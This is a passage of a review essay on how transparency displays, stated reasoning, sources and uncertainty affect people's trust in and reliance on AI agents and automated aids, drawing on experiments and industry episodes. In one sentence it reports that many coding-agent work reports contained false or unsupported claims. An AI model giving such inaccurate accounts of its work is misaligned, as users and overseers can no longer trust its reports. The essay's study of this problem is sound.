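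The backlash is weak evidence that secrecy reduces users' trust in an AI company, because quality really had fallen. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Someone who cancelled because the agent kept forgetting things may have judged it correctly. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of the decline would require comparing two groups of users who went through the same decline, only one of which got an explanation.

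Anthropic did announce the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product, but users still complained. It then added notices at start-up and a more visible effort control, but most people stayed on the medium setting. They may have preferred it, or they may not have taken in the notices.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier decline, in August and September 2025, when the company also could not at first tell reports of a real fault from the usual complaints. The 2026 episode shows only that users could notice the agent had got worse but could not find out why, so they could not work out which tasks were still safe to give it.

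### What developers disclose

Developers could help by publishing how they build and test their agents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of the companies that build the underlying models, gives those companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. They were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

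Some of that fall comes from stricter scoring. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also cautions that the criteria changed, but it reports large falls at individual companies, such as Meta's from 60 to 31. The addition of new companies cannot explain Meta's fall, though the stricter criteria might explain part of it.

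The AI Agent Index is closer to what users of agents need. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about outside testing. Nine had published capability test scores. According to the project's website, MIT's *The AI Agent Index*, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents have a disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries, so some of the missing information may exist but not be public.

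Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only Claude Code had public information on all eight safety entries. They published that result in February 2026, the same month Claude Code users were complaining about "Read 3 files". Published evaluations can help a developer estimate how well an agent does on average, but to judge a particular repair to the invoice code, the developer needs to know which files the agent opened.

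## What experiments show about transparency and trust

Seeing which files an agent opened might help a developer judge its work, or might only make the developer more confident in it. Researchers can test this by giving people the same agent with different displays and recording how often they accept its output when it is right and when it is wrong. If both rates rise by similar amounts, people trust the agent more but are no better at judging it. If the gap between the rates widens, people have become better at telling good output from bad, so their trust is better calibrated from case to case. Many experiments also ask people to rate their trust, and these ratings often change differently from their decisions.

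### Choosing between two plans

The strongest evidence for transparency comes from a simulation of military robots. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), participants commanded a group of unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. For every mission, the agent recommended a plan A and offered a plan B as second choice, and the participant picked one. Participants also received intelligence messages, only some of which were relevant. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of something the agent's calculations didn't include, such as the commander's intent.

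Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the agent's plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles it had chosen. The third also showed uncertainties, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

The acceptance rates below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency. The review gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the size of each improvement, so the rate in the first row is calculated by subtraction.

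| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Accepted plan A when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 45% | 31 points |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 points |

The agent's plan A was right in five of every eight missions, or 62.5% of the time. Participants accepted it about 64% of the time with the simplest display and 63% with the fullest. Their overall reliance therefore matched the agent's accuracy even with the simplest display, and the extra information changed only which plans they accepted. Their mistakes fell from about two and a half in eight missions to about one. Statements of uncertainty cut acceptance of wrong plans by 14 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by only two.

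Trust also rose on one of the two scales that Bhaskara describes. Participants trusted the agent's suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, but their trust in how it analysed information did not change. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

Two features of this experiment made transparency especially useful. The information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants also knew things that the agent had not taken into account, so they could check its reasons against what they knew. For example, if the agent picked a plan for its speed when the commander had asked for wide coverage, the mistake was easy to see. A coding agent's user can't be sure that the information it gives is accurate, since many of the work reports that Yang and colleagues checked contained a false or unsupported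 claim.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues that separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty. Participants again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but this time they took longer. In the early account of this work that Bhaskara reviewed, participants also rated that display the least usable, but the account lacked the statistics needed to tell whether the difference was more than chance.

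### Fog on the road

More information did not always help, even within the same research programme. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while answering messages from command and watching for threats. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route, and some of its recommendations were wrong. Each participant received one of three kinds of message: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a reason, such as dense fog ahead, or the recommendation with a reason and the age of the information.

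In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who got the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who got the recommendation alone. Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit, and participants who got both the reason and the age did not differ significantly from those who got no reason. The three groups were about equally likely to reject a good recommendation, so the reason reduced misuse without causing under-use.

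The extra number, the age of the fog report, was relevant but hard to use, because the fog might have lifted or thickened in the past hour and the message did not show which. Participants who could not work out what the number meant may have left the decision to RoboLeader. Participants may also have taken the extra detail as a sign that RoboLeader had been thorough. The experiment could not separate these explanations, and a less ambiguous third message might have had a different effect.

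According to Bhaskara, people who were given only the reason reported the least trust and made the fewest wrong acceptances. Trust was highest among people who were also told the age of the report. The differences in trust were small, and an overall test did not detect one, although a direct comparison of these two groups did. A designer who had only the trust ratings would have chosen the longer message, which led to more misuse.

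In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, so they had less to learn from being told about the fog. RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacent acceptance. Participants' own tendency towards complacency mattered more. Those who scored low on a questionnaire measuring it did better than high scorers when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none. The reasons seem to have harmed high scorers more than they helped others.

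Together with Mercado's experiment, this suggests that an agent's reasons are most useful to someone who knows enough to question them but still needs them to make a decision. For example, a developer who wrote the invoice code last week may not need the agent's theory about double clicks, and someone who joined the company yesterday may be unable to judge it.

### What the reviews found

Bhaskara covers five studies, including those by Mercado, Stowers and Wright. Showing people the agent's reasons usually improved their decisions. Also showing them its predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve decisions further, with Mercado's results the main exception. In an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright, people who got predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than people who got reasons alone.

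The results for trust were even less consistent. In a study of the robotic mule, trust rose when the display added predictions of what would happen, then fell slightly when it added information about uncertainty. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included information about uncertainty. None of the five studies directly tested whether transparency gave people a more accurate picture of how the agent worked, which is how it is supposed to improve reliance.

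A later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), selected 17 experiments from 1,575 papers. It reports that transparency has a promising effect on performance and on people's grasp of the situation when they respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work. Only two experiments found that transparency increased mental workload. The review does not combine the results into one estimate, and it does not cover trust. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and in 12 of them the participants were not experts in the task.

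Skraaning and Jamieson ran experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators. When displays and messages made the automatic activity of individual components visible, operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. But when a single agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, operators who had separate displays of the agent's activities detected fewer deviations in the plant, and checked less information about the plant, than operators without those displays.

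This is the closest parallel in the older research to a person supervising an AI agent through a long task. Watching the automation may have left the operators with less attention for the plant. A developer who follows a live list of an agent's steps could likewise spend less time looking at the program. The component displays avoided the problem by showing the automation's activity next to the equipment it affected. A coding tool might similarly attach the agent's reason for an edit to the edited line.

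Some of this literature treats higher trust as better calibration. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015) reports that people who received more information about a simulated robot trusted it more, and concludes that the display is effective for "appropriate trust calibration". But more trust means better calibration only if people trusted the robot too little beforehand. An experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones distinguished higher trust from better calibration, according to the summary in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust that came from transparency led them to reject more of its mistakes.

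### A clear formula and a strange apartment

The best-known evidence against transparency comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The experiments used a statistical model that predicted the prices of New York apartments from either two features or all eight shown on the screen. Some participants saw the model's formula, in which each bathroom, for example, added $350,000 to the price. Others saw only its predictions. Within each experiment, everyone judged the same apartments, and the two versions of the model gave the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

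The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Departing from the predictions made their estimates less accurate, because on average the model did better than people who adjusted them.

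The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued it far too highly because it added the full amount for every bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot this problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see it. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the formula's prediction. However, an unplanned analysis found that people who saw the formula made worse estimates of that apartment's price.

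A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices more typical of the United States, gave similar results. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments' prices, which suggests that too much detail was part of the problem.

The other two experiments help explain why. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, which is a simple form of cognitive forcing. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the strange apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People had probably been too focused on the formula to notice the bathrooms.

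These experiments also offer little support for the idea that hiding a model's workings makes people trust it less. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the two models equally closely. In the second, even the difference in confidence was too small to detect. One reason for caution is that participants in both experiments received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for noticing a mistake.

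### Reading a language model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is easier to follow than a pricing model's formula, but unlike the formula, it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such reasoning helps people recognise wrong answers or just persuades them to accept more answers, right or wrong.

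In one experiment, 125 high-school graduates were divided into five groups of 25. Each person judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. The AI had got four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
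|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as wide with full reasoning as with arguments on both sides. "False trust",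 the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no reasoning or argument.

None of these differences is very certain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments is about as large as chance would usually produce. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers is roughly twice that large relative to chance, but this comparison overstates the evidence because it treats several judgments by the same person as independent. Even the better groups were correct only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

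The participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, the highest figure for any group, although another model had written it afterwards. They rated the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5%. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. This comparison is correlational, so it cannot prove that feeling well informed caused the errors.

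*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined which flaws in written reasoning people notice. Each of 800 participants read one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had edited many of the pieces of reasoning to introduce one type of flaw each. Every participant saw reasoning, so the study cannot establish whether seeing it raises trust.

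| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Leaves out a necessary step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Includes an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice. They were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six AI models wrote for similar scenarios, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of samples. The coding agent that blamed double clicks for the duplicate invoices left out automatic renewals, and only a reader who already knew about the renewals could notice the omission.

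People who missed a flaw in the AI's reasoning rated their trust at 3.12 on average, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed the flaw gave an average of 1.99. Confident wording made flaws harder to notice. With neutral wording, 47.0% of people reported an error, compared with 40.5% when the text used phrases such as "without doubt". Average trust was 2.70 in both cases, so a company could not have learned from a trust survey that its users had become less critical.

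Moral questions are an unusual test because people can reasonably disagree about the answers, and participants may have judged the reasoning by whether they liked the verdict. However, the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Few products do this, so everyday readers may notice even fewer errors. Having another AI model check the reasoning would not remove the problem. The six models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. In a separate test, instructions to look for omissions raised detection to 90%, but half of the sound reasoning was then wrongly flagged.

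### When information helps

Information seems more likely to improve reliance when it differs a lot between the agent's right and wrong answers and users can easily notice the difference. In Mercado's experiment, the reasons given for a wrong plan conflicted with the participant's orders. The apartment formula was the same for every apartment, so readers could spot a mistake only if they also thought about the bathrooms. A confident argument also reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

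Information can affect people's trust in an agent by making it look competent, even if it doesn't help them tell when the agent is right or wrong. An agent that gives reasons seems to have thought about the problem, and one that says how old its information is seems careful. In a later experiment with the camouflaged soldiers, Dzindolet and colleagues found that even explaining why a system makes mistakes can raise trust in it when that trust is undeserved.

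A display that makes an agent look more competent can help or harm, depending on how reliable the agent is and how serious its errors are. Suppose a new display raises the share of an agent's fixes that a developer accepts by ten percentage points, for right and wrong fixes alike. If 80 of every 100 fixes are right, the developer accepts eight more good fixes and two more bad ones. That is an improvement unless accepting a bad fix does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If only 50 are right, the developer accepts five more of each, and the display does harm whenever accepting a bad fix is worse than rejecting a good one. The display also does more damage where errors are more serious, such as in code that handles payments.

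A display that widens the gap between how often developers accept right fixes and how often they accept wrong ones avoids this trade-off. If it raises acceptance of right fixes by ten points and lowers acceptance of wrong ones by ten, the developer whose agent is right 80% of the time accepts eight more right fixes and two fewer wrong ones out of every 100. This is better however serious the errors are, provided the display does not take too long to read.

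### Sources and stated uncertainty

A source lets the user check the agent's answer against something outside the agent. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues that compared sources with explanations. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Mercado found the same pattern with reasons and uncertainty.

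But sources help only if people use them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from scientific papers. It marks claims the papers do not support and points out relevant claims the answer omits. They asked 26 researchers to edit text written by a language model, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. The participants trusted the model less after using the new interface, but they did not edit its text significantly more. They liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered, and they had limited time.

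In this case, extra information lowered trust but did not change reliance. It is unclear whether the lower trust was better calibrated, because the researchers measured how much of the text people changed, and someone can change a great deal without fixing the errors. The comparison was also with ordinary citations, which may already provide much of the benefit that Kim and colleagues found. Still, the participants' behaviour fits the account that the effort of checking discourages people from doing it. Even when an interface shows that a claim has no support, the user still has to find out what is true and rewrite the sentence.

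Stated uncertainty is quicker to read than a source, but its value depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

The two developers who could not tell local bugs from distant ones would have the same trouble. If their agent reports 75% confidence in every fix, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but they learn nothing about which fixes to accept. If it reports 95% for local bugs and 55% for distant ones, they can use it only for local bugs. They will still accept the one local fix in 20 that is wrong, because it has the same score as the correct ones.

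Warnings can also make people more cautious about everything. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite experiments in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced over-reliance. These measures often took up users' time and did not reliably help them rely on the right answers. In another study they cite, highlighting text according to the model's confidence did help users catch errors.

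All of this assumes that the stated confidence is accurate. Mercado's participants saw only accurate information. Palod and colleagues cite research finding that language models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words, particularly on specialised tasks. A user who sees "95% confident" on fixes that succeed 70% of the time would be better off with no number.

Another approach is to measure what happens inside the model instead of asking it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a chat display that estimates six traits, including flattery and toxicity, from the model's neural activations. When they instructed the model to show a trait at a set level, the estimates closely matched that level. Then 246 people predicted how a chatbot would behave, talked to it and rated its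 behaviour. Some had no display, some had a fixed one and others had one that updated during the conversation.

Both displays made people's judgments of the chatbot more accurate, by about a third of a standard deviation, and reduced their overconfidence in their own predictions. The updating display worked better than the fixed one. These gains in calibration did not depend on persuading anyone to trust the chatbot more. However, the displays show a chatbot's manner, and a developer with a faulty invoice repair needs to know whether the repair works. An internal measure would help the developer only if its readings differed between sound and faulty code, which Karny and colleagues did not test.

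## How users come to disregard capable agents

Without a display that separates an agent's good work from its bad work, users learn about the agent mainly from the errors they notice. A developer who can't tell why an agent got a bug wrong might take the error as typical, go back to fixing every bug by hand, and perhaps give up on other agents too. If the agent was weak only on distant bugs, the developer has also given up its 95% success rate on local ones.

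Experiments support most of these steps, but whether people give up an aid that would do better depends a lot on the choice researchers offer them.

### Expecting a near-perfect machine

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers with help from a computer aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

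Part of the problem was the students' high expectations. In an earlier experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to predict how many errors their helper would make over 200 photographs. Students who were about to work with the computer aid predicted 14 on average, and those who were about to get a previous participant's answers predicted 46. The instructions had warned both groups that the helper was not perfect. A computer aid that made 30 errors would therefore have made about twice as many as students expected, while a person who made 30 would have done better than expected.

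In three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found that the students rated automated aids above human ones but under-used the automated aids more. The researchers attribute this to a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines don't make mistakes.

An unexpected error also carries more information than an expected one. Suppose a developer gives one bug to an agent and another to a colleague. The developer thinks the agent probably gets 5% of fixes wrong, but allows a 10% chance that it is unsuited to this code and gets half wrong. The developer thinks the colleague probably gets 23% wrong, but allows the same 10% chance that the colleague lacks the skills for this code and gets half wrong. Then each makes a mistake, and the developer updates both estimates by the rules of probability.

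| | Agent | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate beforehand | 9.5% | 25.7% |
| Chance of being unsuited to the work, after one error | 53% | 19% |
| Expected error rate after one error | 28.7% | 28.3% |

This developer has no bias against machines, yet one mistake triples the error rate they expect from the agent and hardly changes the rate they expect from the colleague. Losing confidence in automation quickly can therefore be a reasonable correction for starting with too much.

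The correction should also be easy to reverse, because five correct fixes in a row would lower the chance that the agent is unsuited from 53% to about 4%. But a developer who has stopped using the agent will never see those fixes, so a reasonable first reaction can become lasting under-use.

### Choosing the worse forecaster

People can reject an aid even after learning that it does better than they do, which high expectations cannot explain. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Moes and colleagues in which students completed 200 trials and then learned that their automated aid had made half as many errors as they had. Although the students could earn rewards for correct decisions, 67% chose to ignore the aid's decisions, against their own interest.

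Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied this behaviour in five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In three experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business-school students had done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In four experiments, different groups first saw the results of the model's practice predictions, a person's, both or neither. In the other, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's predictions or a person's would determine their bonus. That person was the participant in all but one experiment, where it was an earlier participant.

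The model did better in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the business-school task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Those who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. The pattern also appeared in an analysis limited to people who had seen the model do better, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons.

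Participants in the first experiment also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Results seen before choosing | Confidence in the model | Confidence in oneself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who saw the model's errors were about as confident in it as in themselves, much as the developer ended up with similar estimates for the agent and the colleague. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their self-confidence.

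Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, although equal confidence should have produced a roughly even split. So the model's errors removed its advantage, and a preference for human judgment then led people to choose the human. This preference extended beyond their own judgment, since people also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions. They seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, but that comparison is between separate experiments.

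Self-confidence mattered here, as it did in the pasteurisation plant. In the second experiment, some participants earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. They were more confident than the others in their own predictions but equally confident in the model's, and they were less likely to choose the model.

These experiments are limited evidence about agents because the stakes were low and people could see the model make large errors. In the first experiment, people would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves. The model's predictions for business-school students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who watched it saw many large misses. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people would choose a model with a large enough advantage, such as one that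 predicts every outcome exactly. A coding agent that fixes 95% of local bugs may be closer to that than their model was.

### Giving reasons for an error

If people abandon an aid because they cannot tell why it failed, explaining the failure should help. In their 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more. An explanation lets a user connect an error to one kind of case instead of the whole system. For example, a developer who learns that an agent missed a bug because it searched only nearby files can keep using it for bugs that start in nearby files.

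However, this held even when the trust was undeserved, perhaps because users who know why an aid makes errors still don't know how often it makes them. "It can mistake a shadow for a soldier" is equally true of an aid that is wrong 5% of the time and one that is wrong 45% of the time. Someone who hears only the reason may excuse too many errors and move from under-use to misuse. Adding separate error rates for local and distant bugs to the explanation would avoid this.

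### Letting people change the answer

Another remedy lets people correct errors that remain unexplained. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had 288 people predict how 20 high-school students ranked on a mathematics test. Everyone learned that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups then chose between the model's predictions and their own, under different rules.

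| What participants could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Use its predictions unchanged | 32% |
| Change up to 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount | 73% |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

Use of the model more than doubled when people had a little control over its predictions. Those who could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles changed them by less than five on average. Because their final predictions stayed close to the model's, they were more accurate and earned larger bonuses than people who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all.

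In a further experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people want some control over the outcome but care little how much. They also found that people preferred to be able to modify predictions made by an ordinary earlier participant, so the desire for control is not specific to machines.

Learning that an aid is imperfect may be enough to put people off, even if they haven't seen it make an error. Participants given the all-or-nothing choice had read the model's average error but had not watched it fail, and only 32% chose to use it. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, most people who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it.

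Users of AI agents can usually edit the output, so they seldom face the all-or-nothing choice that produced the 32% figure. This may be one reason so many developers use AI tools whose accuracy they distrust. But the ability to edit may not help as much with code as with predictions. Moving a prediction by five percentiles can do only limited harm, while changing one line of a program can break it. A developer also has to understand an agent's fix before changing it, which takes much longer than adjusting a prediction.

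### False alarms

Some agents look for problems instead of fixing them, and their false alarms wear users down even when most of their judgments are correct. Suppose an agent reviews 1,010 code changes for security flaws, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. The agent flags nine of these and 50 (5%) of the 1,000 harmless changes. It judges about 95% of the changes correctly, but only nine of its 59 alarms are real.

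The developer who investigates these alarms sees 50 mistakes and may start to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. When the agent misses a flaw, there is no alarm to investigate, so the developer may never hold that error against it. Users can therefore trust two agents with equal error rates very differently, depending on which errors the users see.

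Dzindolet and colleagues cite experiments by Bliss and colleagues in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry-wolf effect. Such publicity should help when people underestimate the alarm, but it can't do much for the code-reviewing agent, whose alarms are false 85% of the time.

Ignoring such alarms may even be the right decision. For example, an alarm might have a 15% chance of being real and take $50 worth of time to investigate. If the flaw would cost $1,000, investigating saves $150 on average, so the developer should investigate. If the flaw would cost $300, investigating saves only $45 on average, so the developer should ignore the alarm, even though their opinion of the agent is the same.

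In the mining-drill experiment by Zuniga and colleagues, false alarms did not discourage students from checking, which took almost no effort. People probably neglect alarms only when the alarms are often false and also take a lot of effort to investigate.

A less sensitive agent can therefore catch more flaws in practice. Suppose the designers raise the threshold so that the agent flags only seven of the ten flaws but just 1% of the harmless changes. It raises 17 alarms, of which 41% are real. At $300 a flaw, each alarm is worth about $124, so the developer should investigate them all and will find seven flaws. With the more sensitive agent, the same developer would have ignored every alarm and found none. An analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which Dzindolet and colleagues describe, similarly concluded that the alarm setting that works best for an automated aid alone is not the best one for the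 aid and its operator together.

High stakes make each alarm more valuable, but they may also make people more determined to do the job themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues mention interviews in which Gulf War veterans said they had turned off their automated systems. The researchers suspect that under-use is a bigger problem than misuse in combat, although their laboratory experiments did not vary the stakes.

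### Paying to use a fallible AI tool

Most of this evidence concerns aids that give a number or a yes-or-no answer. Generative AI differs partly because its abilities are uneven. It can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". Failures at easy tasks might be especially off-putting, because someone who sees an AI miscount the letters in a word may wonder what else it gets wrong.

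*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors on easy and hard tasks affect reliance, using 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. For some participants, the failures were all on the simplest diagrams; for others, they were all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The bidding rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

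The last column below shows what one attempt is worth to someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration.

| Failures seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Expected winnings at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, as the chain of steps predicts. But between the top and bottom rows, bids fell by only six cents, while expected winnings fell by 20 cents. If people treated each error as a sign that the whole tool was bad, their bids should have fallen more.

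Bids for the most reliable tool were also well below expected winnings. This looks like under-use, but some participants may instead have doubted the instructions they had to write for the new diagrams, and others may have disliked the risk of paying for nothing. No group saw the tool succeed every time, so the experiment cannot show how much damage the first error does.

Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively). Participants' general expectations of how much AI would help them fell slightly more after errors on easy tasks, so task difficulty may have affected their attitudes but not what they would pay.

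Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of failure were easy to recognise. A participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could predict its next failure as well as one who noticed that it failed only on complex ones. Participants also got a summary of the results before bidding, which users of a coding agent seldom get. The pattern of a coding agent's failures may also be much harder to work out. As a next step, the researchers propose varying how easily people can learn the pattern.

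### When an AI declines to advise

If an AI withheld advice when it was likely to be wrong, users would have fewer errors to hold against it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond to the withholding itself. Its 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

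| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Silence made self-rated experts more willing to take advice. Everyone else became less willing, though this drop was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant.

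Errors could not have caused the experts' reluctance, because the advice was always sound and nobody learned during the experiment whether they or the AI had been right. Experts who got advice every time still accepted less of it as the experiment went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the accumulating effort of weighing advice against one's own judgment, which eased when the AI gave no advice. If they are right, people can come to rely less on a capable AI without ever seeing it fail.

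The experiment's result could have other explanations. Each question had two equally good answers. When the AI always advised, two of its middle recommendations were to pick the other good answer, even for people who had already chosen a good one. Experts may have found these second opinions as pointless as false alarms, and the group with silences got none of them. Participants in that group also read that the AI would speak when its input was likely to help. The researchers actually chose the silences at random, so the experts who became more receptive were responding to a policy the AI did not follow. As with the explanations for the soldier-detecting aid's errors, people relied on the AI more without having better reason to.

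The low figure of 38.2% does not measure under-use, because people whose first answer was good lost nothing by keeping it. However, an exploratory analysis suggests that experts in the group with silences accepted more of the advice that would improve their answers, and that their decisions became more accurate.

### When people prefer the machine

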